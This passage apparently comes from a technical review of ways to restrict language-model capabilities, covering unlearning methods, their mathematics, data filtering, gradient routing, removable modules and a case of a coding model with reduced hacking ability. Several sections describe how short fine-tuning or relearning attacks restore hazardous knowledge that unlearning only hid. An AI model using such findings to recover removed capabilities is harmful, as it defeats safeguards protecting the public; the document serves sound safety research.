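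The effects of several restrictions on a margin don't always add up, because networks can contain backups. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) examined how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three attention heads, small units that move information between tokens, normally supply the name. Deleting them lowered the margin over "John", originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight other heads took over. Deleting all eleven did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects. They also prove that tests of single components in the intact model may fail to distinguish an idle backup from a component that does nothing. A restriction could therefore look harmless on its own only because backups compensate for it.

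Damage also accumulates when other kinds of restriction are combined. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *FIT to Forget*, found that one unlearning request barely affected Llama-3-8B, but that its performance on retained material fell rapidly within 25 successive requests. *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (2026) found that successive requests reduced utility more than separate ones did at similar levels of forgetting. One reason is that requests often overlap, so the method keeps suppressing material that the model has already partly forgotten. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) reduced this loss of utility by making each new change perpendicular to the directions of earlier deletions. Steering vectors can also interfere with one another. *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors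 with Contextual Gates* (2026) cites earlier findings that adding several at the same layer can be destructive and that spreading them over separate layers works better.

### Testing and designing combinations

The most reliable approach is to measure every combination that users will get. This is quick for small models. Vanagas and colleagues measured twelve settings of SmolLM2, including the combinations, in about seven minutes. But ten restrictions have 1,023 possible combinations, and twenty have more than a million.

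Software testers face the same growth in the number of combinations. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, from the US standards agency NIST, reports that nearly all software failures involve only one to six factors, so testers can cover all the small combinations and skip the rest. Failures caused by shrinking margins need not follow this pattern. If each of ten restrictions subtracts 0.11 from a margin of 1.0, the answer is still correct under any nine of them but wrong under all ten.

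It makes sense to test all the restrictions together first. If lowering a control never improves the retained capabilities, this combination does the most damage to them, and a developer who finds that damage acceptable can accept every smaller combination. The developer should leave some room for error because the assumption is only roughly true. In Qwen3-1.7B, unrelated subjects lost 6.0 points under the biology and chemistry settings but only 3.7 under all three.

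A developer can also choose restrictions that leave large margins. If every retained answer starts with a margin of 1.0 and each restriction may subtract at most 0.3, three restrictions leave a margin of at least 0.1, provided their effects are additive. This requires measuring margins as well as accuracy when choosing each setting. A hidden backup could still make the calculation wrong.

Finally, the developer can search for one setting that meets all of a user's restrictions. In 24 runs on Qwen3-1.7B, no combination of separately chosen settings stayed within the 10% perplexity limit, but a joint search found settings that did. However, each set of restrictions needs its own search, so the developer could no longer get Carla's setting just by combining Ana's and Ben's.

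## Editing the weights after training

Privilege levels and steering vectors leave the original weights intact, so they offer no protection once someone has those weights. Unlearning changes the weights, so its effects could remain after a theft or a public release.

The developer starts with a forget set, which contains the texts whose effect on the model should be removed, and usually a retain set, which represents everything the model should keep. In the running example, the forget set might contain papers on making viruses more transmissible, and the retain set might contain ordinary biology papers and general text.

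### The main methods

The simplest method, gradient ascent, runs training backwards and raises the loss on the forget set. The loss has no upper limit, so the weights keep changing long after the model has stopped giving the unwanted answers, and eventually the whole model breaks down. A common remedy, GradDiff, adds the retain set and minimises

R(θ) − ρF(θ),

where θ stands for the weights, R and F are the losses on the retain and forget sets, and ρ sets the strength of the unlearning.

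Negative Preference Optimization (NPO) weakens the push as it takes effect. For each answer in the forget set, it compares the current probability p with the probability p₀ before unlearning, and minimises

−(2/β) log σ(−β log(p/p₀)).

Here σ is an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1, and β sets how soon the push fades. With β = 1, an answer that has become 100 times less likely gets only about 2% of the original push. A variant called SimNPO leaves out the comparison with p₀.

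The unlearning method in *Efficient Utility-Preserving Machine Unlearning with Implicit Gradient Surgery* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2025) limits how fast the loss on retained data may rise at each step. Suppose a model has two weights, and the gradient is (1, 0) for the retained loss and (−2, 1) for the unlearning objective. A step against the unlearning gradient would raise the retained loss at a rate of 2. With a tolerance of 0.5, the method replaces (−2, 1) with (−0.5, 1), which lowers that rate to 0.5. The total rise in retained loss is then at most roughly the sum of each step's size times its tolerance. Because the limit applies only to the average loss, a narrow skill can still be damaged without the average rising much.

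RMU, short for Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, works on the activations h(x) at a chosen layer. It minimises

‖h(x) − c·u‖² on the forget set + α‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖² on the retain set,

where u is a random direction, c its size, h₀ the original activations and α the weight on keeping them. Later layers then receive nearly the same meaningless vector for every hazardous question.

Other methods, including one that Wybitul and colleagues tested, push the weights far from their original values in the hope of making the lost capability harder to restore.

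A developer can also make a very small edit by deleting selected weights or adding a low-rank change to a matrix. LoRA, the usual low-rank method, keeps the original matrix W fixed and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product BA is added to W. A rank-two change adds only two rank-one matrices to W.

### Comparison with a retrained model

To make retrain equivalence precise, Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, measure the distance between the unlearned model and one retrained from scratch without the forget set, on m test inputs:

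d = (1/m) Σ ‖unlearned prediction on xᵢ − retrained prediction on xᵢ‖².

The unlearned model meets the standard if d is at most some tolerance ε.

GradDiff produces a different model from retraining without the unwanted data. Suppose the model is a single number θ, fitted by squared error to nine retained examples with target 1 and one unwanted example with target 4. Training on all ten gives θ = 1.3, and retraining on the nine gives θ = 1. GradDiff with ρ = 1 gives θ = 0.625, because it pushes up the error on the unwanted example, while retraining ignores that example.

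Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail (2026), in *Loss is Not Behavior*, derive this gap for linear regression in general:

gap in outputs = (ρ/n) K_af (I − (ρ/n) K_ff)⁻¹ e.

Here n is the number of training examples and e is the retrained model's error on the forget set. K_ff measures how distinctive the unwanted examples are given the retained data, and K_af translates the effect to the outputs the developer cares about. In the example, K_ff and K_af are both 1/0.9 and e is 1 − 4 = −3, so the gap is −0.375, as expected. At ρ = 9 the inverse no longer exists, and the objective has no minimum.

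Zhao and colleagues also had small networks forget one handwritten digit. Four methods ended with almost the same loss on that digit, and none of the resulting networks could recognise it. But the typical distance between their outputs on the digit and those of the retrained network ranged from 0.009 to 0.509. SimNPO came closest to the retrained network, mainly because its forget term was almost inactive at the chosen value of β. When the researchers swapped the β values of SimNPO and NPO, each method behaved as the other had. A developer who checks only the loss on the forgotten digit can't tell these outcomes apart.

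### Why the order of training matters

Language models learn in stages, such as pre-training, instruction-following and safety training. Yu and colleagues prove that training in stages creates a further obstacle for local methods, which use only gradients computed on the forget set.

Their proof concerns linear models trained on two datasets, one after the other. Each stage fits the new data while keeping the weights close to where the previous stage left them, so reversing the order gives different weights. Let Δ₀ be the difference between the two models. After t identical steps of gradient ascent it becomes

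Δ_t = (I + M)^t Δ₀, where M = (2η/k) XᵀX.

X contains the k inputs of the forget set and η is the step size. M has no negative eigenvalues, so no part of the difference between the two models shrinks, and the part that lies along the forget inputs grows exponentially. Because the models keep moving apart, they can't both stay near the same retrained model.

The one-dimensional case is easy to follow. Suppose a single weight starts at 0, and each training stage moves it halfway towards that stage's target. The retained data have target 2 and the forget set has target 4. Training on the retained data first takes the weight to 1 and then to 2.5. The other order takes it to 2, where it stays, since it has already reached the second target. Retraining without the forget set gives 1. Now let each step of gradient ascent multiply the distance from 4 by 1.1:

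| Steps | Forget set learned last | Forget set learned first | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.50 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 1.80 | 1.07 | 0.73 |
| 7 | 1.08 | 0.10 | 0.97 |
| 20 | −6.09 | −9.45 | 3.36 |

One model comes closest to the retrained value after four steps of gradient ascent and the other after seven. A developer who knew the training history could stop each at the right step. In a model with many weights, stopping at the right step may still not recover the retrained model, because gradient ascent moves the weights only along the directions of the inputs to be forgotten and leaves every other difference from the retrained model unchanged.

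The theorem guarantees failure only after enough steps. If the two models start close together and the tolerance is loose, both could still be within it after a short run. The theorem covers neither methods that also use the retain set nor certified unlearning, which relies on stronger assumptions about the data or the training.

Yu and colleagues then looked for the same effect in five language models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each one on instructions, facts about invented authors, mathematics and refusals of unsafe requests. They made four versions of each model, which differed only in when the refusals came. Then they unlearned the refusals with gradient ascent, NPO and SimNPO. (This is the reverse of what a safety team would want, but the purpose was to study the effect of order.)

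The order in which a model had learned things made a large difference to unlearning. With gradient ascent, the change in accuracy on school mathematics varied by 24 percentage points between versions of Llama 2 13B and by 28 points between versions of Qwen2.5 14B. In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method, unlearning was slowest when the model had learned the refusals last.

Training order also affected whether unlearning one wording of an answer suppressed another. In a smaller experiment, a model learned two wordings of each unsafe answer and then unlearned one. That wording became unlikely under all six training orders, but the other became unlikely under only two. An unlearning method that worked on one model may therefore behave differently on another, and a developer who downloads an open-weight model usually doesn't know its training history.

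The experiments show that the versions diverge, so a fixed procedure can't make all of them match a single target. They don't show how far each version ends up from that target, because they never compared the models with a retrained one.

### Whether the retrained model is the right goal

Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue in *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* that the term should apply only to attempts to make a model equivalent to one retrained without a precisely specified forget set. Under this definition, the unlearned model must also lose any useful ability that the retrained model would lack.

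The main example is a developer who improves a model's mathematics by training it, without permission, on worked solutions generated by another company's model. If the developer later has to make the model unlearn those solutions, the model must lose both the ability to reproduce them and any general reasoning skill it gained from them.

A model trained on papers about hazardous virology has probably also learned some ordinary laboratory technique from them. Removing the hazardous knowledge while protecting the technique may be sensible, but a developer who does this is no longer trying to match a model retrained without those papers. Yoon and colleagues would call this suppression, editing or alignment, and would judge it by a different test.

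A natural objection is that developers want a safe model, not a copy of one trained without certain data. A retrained model may be worse for users, since it could invent answers about subjects it no longer knows, or still give out the unwanted information because the same facts appear elsewhere in the permitted data. Yoon and colleagues accept both points, but answer that what a model ought to do is a separate question from whether the influence of certain data is gone.

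When the goal is to restrict a capability, the edited model doesn't seem to need to match one retrained without the data that taught it. The same papers may have taught the model about vaccines, and a developer has no reason to destroy that knowledge. The match matters more when someone demands the deletion of private or copyrighted data, because their complaint is about the data themselves. A safety team can still use the retrained model as a baseline for relearning tests.

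A developer who gives up retrain equivalence has to decide which related facts the model should also forget. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model that has to forget that Paris is the capital of France may still say that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) tested a strict standard, under which a model has forgotten a fact only if it can't deduce it from other facts it still knows. Forgetting a single family relationship could require removing more than ten facts. Across 55 such relationships and four language models, none of the four unlearning methods tested reached 80% on both removing the necessary facts and keeping the rest. The methods damaged the models' knowledge of other family relationships more than their knowledge of unrelated biographical facts.

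### Which abilities can be separated

The damage to other abilities depends on what the developer tries to remove. Fu, Duan and Cai (2026), in *SCALPEL*, compared 24 abilities in Llama-3.2-1B, a small open-weight model. For each ability they trained a LoRA change of rank two to minimise

log p(right answer) − log p(wrong answer),

together with penalties that keep the change small and inactive on general text. These are some of their results:

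| Ability targeted | Accuracy on it, before and after | Perplexity afterwards (11.12 before) | Average over all 24 abilities afterwards (49.7% before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 82.5% to 57.5% | 11.05 | 51.3% |
| Mathematics | 100% to 0% | 11.11 | 51.6% |
| Logical reasoning | 93.9% to 51.5% | 11.29 | 46.0% |
| Common sense | 94.9% to 56.4% | 12.42 | 37.9% |
| Reading comprehension | 62.1% to 24.1% | 17.18 | 42.6% |
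| Language generation | 100% to 77.8% | 50.60 | 41.5% |

Translation fell by 25 points with no change in perplexity, but when language generation fell by 22 points, perplexity rose more than fourfold. Fu and colleagues suggest that abilities that involve producing a lot of text rely on parts of the network that all other abilities also use. This fits Wybitul and colleagues' experiment, in which unlearning did less damage to less entangled models.

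Perplexity does not always reflect all of this damage. Targeting common sense raised perplexity only from 11.1 to 12.4, but caused the largest drop in the average across the 24 abilities.

The translation test covers only single words, such as the French for "cat", and the model just has to rank the right word above one wrong one. The percentages imply a test of 40 questions, so the drop of 25 percentage points means ten fewer correct answers. In a separate comparison using the same method, the drop was 20 points.

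The mathematics score of 0% is weaker evidence that the ability is gone than a score near 50% would be, because guessing between two answers should give about 50%. The training objective can produce scores this low because it keeps pushing the model away from the correct answer even after the two answers are equally likely. Translation and logical reasoning ended near 50%, which is closer to what a real loss would look like. However, the unedited model scored far below 50% on a few other abilities, so comparing scores with 50% may be misleading if some questions favour wrong answers for unrelated reasons.

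Fu and colleagues conclude that a two-dimensional change is enough to disable most of these abilities. This doesn't show that an ability occupies only two dimensions, because disrupting a small part of a computation can disable the whole. They add that their change may not be the smallest or only one that works. If a rank-two change disables an ability, subtracting the same change restores it, so the small size of the edit isn't evidence that the ability was removed. They didn't test whether the model could relearn the disabled abilities.

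### Two conditions for a clean edit

In *SCALPEL*, the researchers learn how well a capability can be separated from others only by trying to remove it. In *Where, What, and How to Forget*, Das and Roy (2026) try to measure this before removing anything. Their method, LOCUS, works well if the target capability depends mostly on a small part of the network and the directions that represent it overlap little with those the retained capabilities use.

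One method finds the parts of a network relevant to hazardous questions by pairing each question with a harmless one on the same topic and swapping activations between the two. A part counts as relevant if the harmless activations lower the score on the hazardous question, or if the hazardous activations raise the score on the harmless one. The search moves to smaller parts in stages, keeping the 20% with the largest effects at each stage.

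Within those parts, LOCUS subtracts the activations for each pair of questions and finds the few directions in which the differences are largest. It does something similar for ordinary text. The overlap between the two sets of directions is

Ω = average of cos² θᵢ,

where the θᵢ are the angles between them. Zero means the sets are perpendicular, and one means that the hazardous directions lie entirely within the ordinary ones. LOCUS takes out the shared component and then edits each matrix W to

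W(I − λQQᵀ),

where the columns of Q are the remaining hazardous directions and λ sets the strength. Finally, it raises the loss on hazardous questions by changing about 1% of the weights in the selected parts. Before each of these updates, it removes the components that would most affect the retained text.

The first condition held only loosely. The top fifth of the parts accounted for 58% of the measured effect in Qwen3-8B, and for 51% and 47% in two smaller models. When the edit covered few parts, editing the selected ones usually lowered hazardous scores far more than editing an equal number of random ones, which supports the selection. This advantage shrank as the edit covered more of the network.

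The directions for hazardous knowledge overlapped with those for ordinary text by 0.19 to 0.32. An unrelated set of directions would overlap with the latter by less than 0.02, because Das and Roy used at most 64 directions for ordinary text in Qwen3-8B's 4,096 dimensions. Their description of the result as partial separation therefore understates the overlap. The directions for hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity overlapped with one another by only about 0.1. Hazardous knowledge in each field thus seems to share more with the model's general abilities than with the other hazardous fields.

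LOCUS nonetheless worked well on Qwen3-8B, where it lowered the average score on WMDP, the benchmark of hazardous knowledge, from 62.1% to 38.9% and kept 95.8% of utility. Gradient ascent on all the weights lowered the score to 39.8% but kept only 87.4% of utility. The LOCUS edit for biology lowered the biology score from 64.8% to 37.8%, and the chemistry and cybersecurity scores by less than a percentage point each. This is far more selective than the privilege settings that Vanagas and colleagues found, although they used a smaller model and a different method.

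The individual benchmark scores for gradient ascent imply that it kept about 79% of utility, not the reported 87.4%, whereas the figure for LOCUS agrees with its benchmarks. The error, if it is one, understates LOCUS's advantage over gradient ascent, but it is still a reason to wait for someone to repeat the study before relying on its findings. The utility results also don't include a separate score for ordinary biology, so they can't show what a vaccine researcher would lose.

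### Whether the knowledge is gone

Relearning tests suggest that unlearning usually hides knowledge rather than removing it. In Deeb and Roger's 2024 experiments, fine-tuning a model on some of the lost facts brought most of the others back. The knowledge came back even when they let unlearning ruin much of the model's accuracy on what it was supposed to retain. This makes it less likely that the knowledge survived only because the unlearning methods had to protect other capabilities.

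Results from 2026 are better but not different in kind. Das and Roy gave several unlearned versions of Qwen3-8B the same short fine-tuning on hazardous biology:

| Method | Biology score after unlearning (64.8% before) | Score after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 38.9% | 64.5% |
| Gradient difference | 40.7% | 64.1% |
| Editing representations | 42.3% | 63.8% |
| LOCUS | 37.8% | 58.4% |

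Three of the methods lost almost all of their effect, and LOCUS lost about three quarters of its effect. However, LOCUS slowed recovery. A quarter of the way through the fine-tuning, the LOCUS model scored 44.5%, compared with 61.0% for the gradient-ascent model. Das and Roy therefore claim increased resistance, not irreversible deletion.

In the same study, linear probes missed much of the knowledge that the model still had. In the layers that LOCUS had edited, probes for the answers scored about 31.5%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, which alone would suggest near representational separation. But a little fine-tuning restored most of the lost score, so much of the knowledge must have survived the edit.

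Some unlearning methods move the weights a long way to prevent the network from relearning what was removed. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues proposed one in *From Dormant to Deleted* (2025), which uses a penalty on the weights to make unlearning resist tampering. But distance alone can't guarantee resistance. If one layer multiplies its input by w and the next multiplies the result by v, doubling w and halving v changes both weights but leaves every output the same. These methods therefore still need to be tested against relearning, however far they move the weights.

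Even erasing all the information would not guarantee that an ability stays removed. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) gives examples in which a single step of fine-tuning restores the ability even though the representation contains no information about the answer or the training data never included the target dataset.

The two-weight model shows how this can happen. Suppose the input x is 1 or −1, the right answer is x itself, and the model outputs v·w·x. Setting w to zero makes the intermediate value zero for every input, so no probe can extract information about x from it. If v = 1, one training step on half the squared error, with a step size of 1, moves w back to 1 and makes every answer right again. If v = 0.1, the intermediate value and the output are also zero before training, but the same step brings the output to only a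 hundredth of the right answer.

Removing a capability from a model does not necessarily make it hard to relearn. If a capability takes little training to teach to a model that never had it, even perfect unlearning offers little protection once someone has the weights. This may be true of hazardous virology when the model already knows a great deal of biology.

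## Training a model so that abilities can be separated

Anyone who restricts a finished model has to work with whatever structure ordinary training left. A developer who plans ahead can keep hazardous texts out of the training data, or make the model store what it learns from them in a part that can be removed. Neither approach restricts an existing network, but comparing ordinary models with ones built this way shows which problems ordinary training causes, because those problems disappear. Any that persist probably come from the tasks themselves.

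### Leaving the hazardous texts out

Data filtering means deleting unwanted texts before training. If the filter is perfect, the model meets the standard for removal by definition, because it never had the capability.

O’Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. Their strong filter deleted every document containing at least two terms from a list of biology keywords, which removed 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training. In the short final phase, a weaker version used a small classifier to keep flagged documents that looked harmless. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training.

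The filtered models did no better than chance on WMDP questions about hazardous biology that offered no answer options. The filters had only minor effects on general tests, including academic biology. O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on about 300 million tokens of text about hazardous biology, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as long as models with the best earlier safeguards added after training. One of those safeguards, Circuit Breaking, scrambles activations on hazardous topics. It stopped working even after fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text. Fine-tuning on the same text did not change the filtered models' scores.

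This only partly answers the worry that a model with a good knowledge of biology would learn the hazardous part almost at once, because the filters also deleted a lot of harmless biology, which an attacker may have had to replace too. The study's classifier catches 98% of hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous, according to *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025).

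Filtering gave no protection when the missing information was in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues used the abstracts of biology papers to write 1,000 questions that a non-expert could easily answer with the abstract at hand. The filtered models also did well when given the abstracts. Better training data can't solve this, since any model that can handle scientific English and ordinary biology can use a passage about a virus absent from its training data. Adding Circuit Breaking stopped the filtered models from using the abstracts, but no defence withstood fine-tuning combined with access to the abstracts.

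O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many for an attacker who can already run a hundred. They expect high-quality hazardous training data to be harder to get than computing time. They note that the WMDP datasets and tests, which are fairly harmless stand-ins for such data, cost more than $200,000 to make.

Good labels are also expensive for the defender. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes filtering as effective against some capabilities but difficult at scale, because of costs, classification errors and the dependence of harmfulness on context. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) points out that unwanted passages often occur inside harmless documents, so deleting whole documents also removes good text.

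### Choosing which weights learn from a text

Gradient routing keeps the hazardous texts and controls which weights learn from them. In its simplest form, each training step changes a weight w to

w − η · α · (gradient of the loss with respect to w),

where η is the step size. The factor α is 1 if this weight may learn from this text and 0 if it may not. The developer sets α from the text's label, and after training deletes the weights that learned from the unwanted texts.

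Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Gradient Routing* and found that it also captures related examples that were not labelled, an effect they call absorption. They trained a language model so that whenever the next token was "California", gradients could pass through only one dimension of the activations in most of its layers. After training, the tokens most closely aligned with that dimension included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although they had never routed those tokens there.

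Shilov and colleagues developed a variant, selective gradient masking, which researchers later used to produce the Wikipedia models with different degrees of entanglement. It reserves some attention heads and feed-forward neurons in every layer for the target. These are the rules if the target is biology:

| Training text | Removable weights | All other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | Learn | Stay fixed |
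| Labelled as something else | Switched off | Learn |
| Label missing or uncertain | Learn | Learn |

Switching off the removable weights for other texts trains the rest of the network to work without them. An unlabelled biology text may change any weight (last row of the table), but in practice most of the learning still goes into the removable part. To see how this can happen, suppose a network has two paths to its output, and each path multiplies the input by one weight and then by another. After some labelled training, both weights on the removable path are 0.9, and both on the ordinary path are 0.1. An unlabelled biology text then updates all four weights. The gradient on each weight is proportional to the other weight on the same path, so one small step strengthens the removable path 81 times as much as the ordinary one (0.9² compared with 0.1²). As the removable part gets better at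 predicting biology, less error remains for the other weights to correct.

Shilov and colleagues saw this pattern when they measured the gradients in a model trained on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the target. Unlabelled Spanish text mainly updated the removable weights. They also varied how much of the Spanish text had no label. The model's Spanish improved quickly with filtering once a little unlabelled text got through, and more slowly with masking. Its English was somewhat worse with masking than with filtering. Less Spanish leaked into the other weights in larger models, although the largest in that comparison had only 64 million parameters.

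Their main test removed biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia. They fine-tuned it on biology until its loss matched that of an unrestricted model, and did the same for three alternatives:

| Method | Biology text needed to undo it |
|---|---|
| RMU, applied after training | 13 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million tokens |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million tokens |
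| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment articles | 92 million tokens |

By this measure, deleting the reserved weights removed biology about as thoroughly as never training on it. The quick return of biology after RMU therefore comes mostly from what ordinary training and RMU left in the weights, not from how easy biology is to relearn. Masking preserved related subjects better than filtering did at the same level of biology loss, but it slowed the learning of general knowledge by about 6%.

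### Several removable modules

With one removable part, a developer can offer two versions of a model. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, built a model with several, using a method they call GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules). They place small extra modules beside the feed-forward block in every layer, one for each restricted domain. The output of the combined layer is

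h_out = E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + … + m_N E_N(h_in).

E₁ is the core block, which is always on. The other E's are the modules, and each m is 1 if its module is used and 0 if it is left out. Four modules allow sixteen settings, so one set of weights can give Ana, Ben and Carla different access.

During training, the label on each batch of text determines which parts run and which parts learn. In their main experiment, Roland and colleagues used these rules:

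- For general text, the core runs and learns. In a fifth of these batches, one randomly chosen module also runs and learns, so that the core gets used to working with modules attached.
- For text from a restricted domain, the core and that domain's module both run. The module always learns, and the core learns in about half of the batches.

"Core" here includes all the shared weights, such as those for attention. Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, describes these weights as frozen while the model learns from restricted text. That is a simplification, because they learn from half of that text. Training them on more of it makes the model better at the restricted domain but separates the domain less cleanly.

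### Reading a compute ratio

Roland and colleagues measure success by comparing each model with a baseline, an ordinary model trained on all the data. They find the point in the baseline's training at which it had the same loss on a domain as the model under test:

compute ratio = (baseline step with the same loss) / (baseline's final step).

For a domain that the model should keep, the ratio should be near 1. For a restricted one, it should be low.

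One of the smaller tests used children's stories sorted by topic. With the module for stories about deadlines switched off, the GRAM model had a compute ratio of 0.61 on those stories, meaning that it predicted them as well as the baseline did after 61% of its training. A filtered model trained without any stories from that category scored 0.65, because predicting them mostly requires knowledge of ordinary English. The GRAM model's score therefore doesn't mean that it kept 61% of an ability.

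The measure also makes small differences in loss look large, because loss falls more slowly as training continues. For instance, if the baseline's loss were proportional to s^(−0.05) after s steps, a ratio of 0.61 would mean a loss only 2.5% above the baseline's. Roland and colleagues reasonably chose the measure because the last small improvements in loss take the most computing power. But a developer can't tell from a low ratio how many virology questions the model can answer.

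### GRAM on dual-use subjects

The main test used models with 800 million parameters and four restricted domains: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. Each domain had about 40 million tokens, compared with 16 billion tokens of web pages, code and general scientific papers. Roland and colleagues included general papers so that the modules would have to learn a subject, not just the style of scientific writing.

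The researchers compared GRAM with five models trained on filtered data, one on general data alone and four on general data plus a single domain. GRAM performed close to the filtered models on general data, on the domains it should keep and on those it should lose, using a fifth of their total training compute. An unlearning method applied to a finished model also raised the loss on the restricted domains, but a little fine-tuning reversed most of the effect.

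A simpler method did just as well in this comparison. It trains a model on general data alone and then adds a separate LoRA change, or adapter, for each domain. But when several domains were on at once, adding up the adapters generally made the model worse, while GRAM predicted virology as well with all four modules on as with the virology module alone. Roland and colleagues don't know why. The result shows that damage doesn't have to build up when changes are combined, the way it did with the privilege settings and successive unlearning requests.

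GRAM also did better when only half of the training data had labels. Its compute ratio on the restricted domains was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and the adapters, because those methods treated unlabelled virology as general text and learned from it. Every part of GRAM runs and learns on unlabelled text. Absorption would explain why so much of the virology still ended up in the virology module, but Roland and colleagues haven't tested that explanation directly.

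### Larger models and relearning

Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, keeping virology and restricting the other three domains. The compute ratio on the restricted domains fell as model size increased, for both GRAM and filtering. They suggest that a small model spends most of its training learning general language, which helps in every domain, while a large model gets past that stage and more of its later improvement comes from specialist content, which filtering removes. The trend looks promising, but they trained only one model per method at 2 and 5 billion parameters, and GRAM's result for retained virology at the largest size was inconsistent with the other results.

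To test for hidden knowledge, Roland and colleagues fine-tuned each model on about 0.5 million tokens from a restricted domain. Recovery was weaker in larger models, partly because the amount of fine-tuning text stayed the same while the training data grew with the model. At 20 training tokens per parameter, the ratio used in the 800-million-parameter test, 0.5 million tokens is about 20% of a domain's original text for the smallest model and 0.2% for the largest. It is also far less than the 92 million tokens used in the Wikipedia experiment or the 300 million used by O'Brien and colleagues. Roland and colleagues say that they had a limited attacker in mind, and that more data should restore part of the capability even in filtered models.

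As with privilege levels, anyone who has the complete weights can switch any disabled modules back on. GRAM therefore protects a released model only if the developer deletes those modules before release.

All the results measure only how well the models predict text, not whether they can complete a task. Roland and colleagues also don't know whether later stages, such as instruction-following and safety training, would make the abilities harder to separate. Anthropic isn't sure it will ever use GRAM in its Claude models.

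The developer must choose the domains before training, and here they were divided by subject. The virology module learned from virology research papers, which would include much of what a vaccine researcher needs. Switching it off therefore restricts the whole field, not just the hazardous part. GRAM makes it easy to restore the field for a trusted researcher, but it doesn't help a developer who wants everyone to have the harmless part. The main results also don't show what happens to neighbouring subjects such as general biology, because they report all the general data as one average.

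### Separating sources instead of subjects

*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) describes models, called NULLs, that separate knowledge by its source. They have a set of shared neurons in each layer, which run for every text, and a large pool of other neurons called sinks. A random number generator uses each source's name to pick a small set of sinks for that source.

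In one experiment, a model with one billion parameters was trained on about six million Wikipedia articles, each treated as a source. Every layer had 500 neurons shared by all articles and 8,000 sinks, of which each article used 100. Two articles would therefore share only one or two sinks per layer on average, so the model doesn't need a separate module for each article.

No one specifies which facts this model should store in the sinks. The shared neurons receive updates from every article, and these interfere with any fact that appears in only one. The sinks get much less interference, so they learn the fact first, which leaves little training signal for the shared neurons to learn it. Facts repeated across many articles accumulate in the shared neurons.

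To remove an article, Ghosal and colleagues switched off its sinks and used those of the most similar article instead. The model lost most of the facts found only in the removed article and kept those that also appeared elsewhere. It also kept some facts found only in that article, but a model retrained without the article could work these out too. On all three kinds of fact, the edited model closely matched the retrained one. Gradient ascent and NPO damaged the shared facts about as quickly as the facts found only in the article. In a second study, the researchers removed the Harry Potter books, and the removal resisted a relearning attack that had reversed gradient-based unlearning in fewer than ten steps.

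This is strong evidence that ordinary training causes much of the difficulty of unlearning a document. But the design is poorly suited to restricting a capability. If a hundred papers describe the same way of growing a virus, the model will tend to store that method in the shared neurons, which stay on. A developer could treat all the virology papers as a single source, as Ghosal and colleagues did with the Harry Potter books, but the shared neurons would still learn from every paper.

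### A coding model with less hacking in its training

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model whose weights it had promised to publish. Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from part of the model's training. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reported that the company kept the model's general coding skills and did not want an open model to advance the frontier of hacking ability.

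The company measured the effect with an internal test, which Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, describes. The model gets the source code of a program with a recently disclosed flaw, such as the Linux kernel, along with the compiled program and a short hint. It has three attempts to write an attack that can run any code it likes. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

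| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained with the cyberattack material | 90.5% |

Without the removal, the score would have been 57.2 points higher than K3's. The removal reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. Allowing three attempts probably hides part of the effect. If every task were equally hard and the attempts were independent, the success rate for a single attempt would be about 54% with the material and 43% without it. Even by this estimate, the released model is far better at these tasks than its predecessor.

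One explanation is that a model can rebuild the capability from general coding skill. Writing an attack on a known flaw involves reading unfamiliar code, working out how a program uses memory, running experiments and fixing what fails. A model that practises these on ordinary software may be able to combine them for an attack, as Michaud and colleagues' networks learned a composite task from simple ones. There would then be little to filter out, since no single body of text teaches the skill.

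The two Kimi models complicate this explanation. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that K3 scored 55.95% on the company's own test of long coding projects and K3.1 Pro scored 61.2%. Coding scores therefore rose only about 5 points, while hacking scores rose nearly 48. K3 was already a capable programmer, so if general skill explains the jump in hacking, it must be a part of general skill that this coding test barely measures, such as persistence over many failed attempts.

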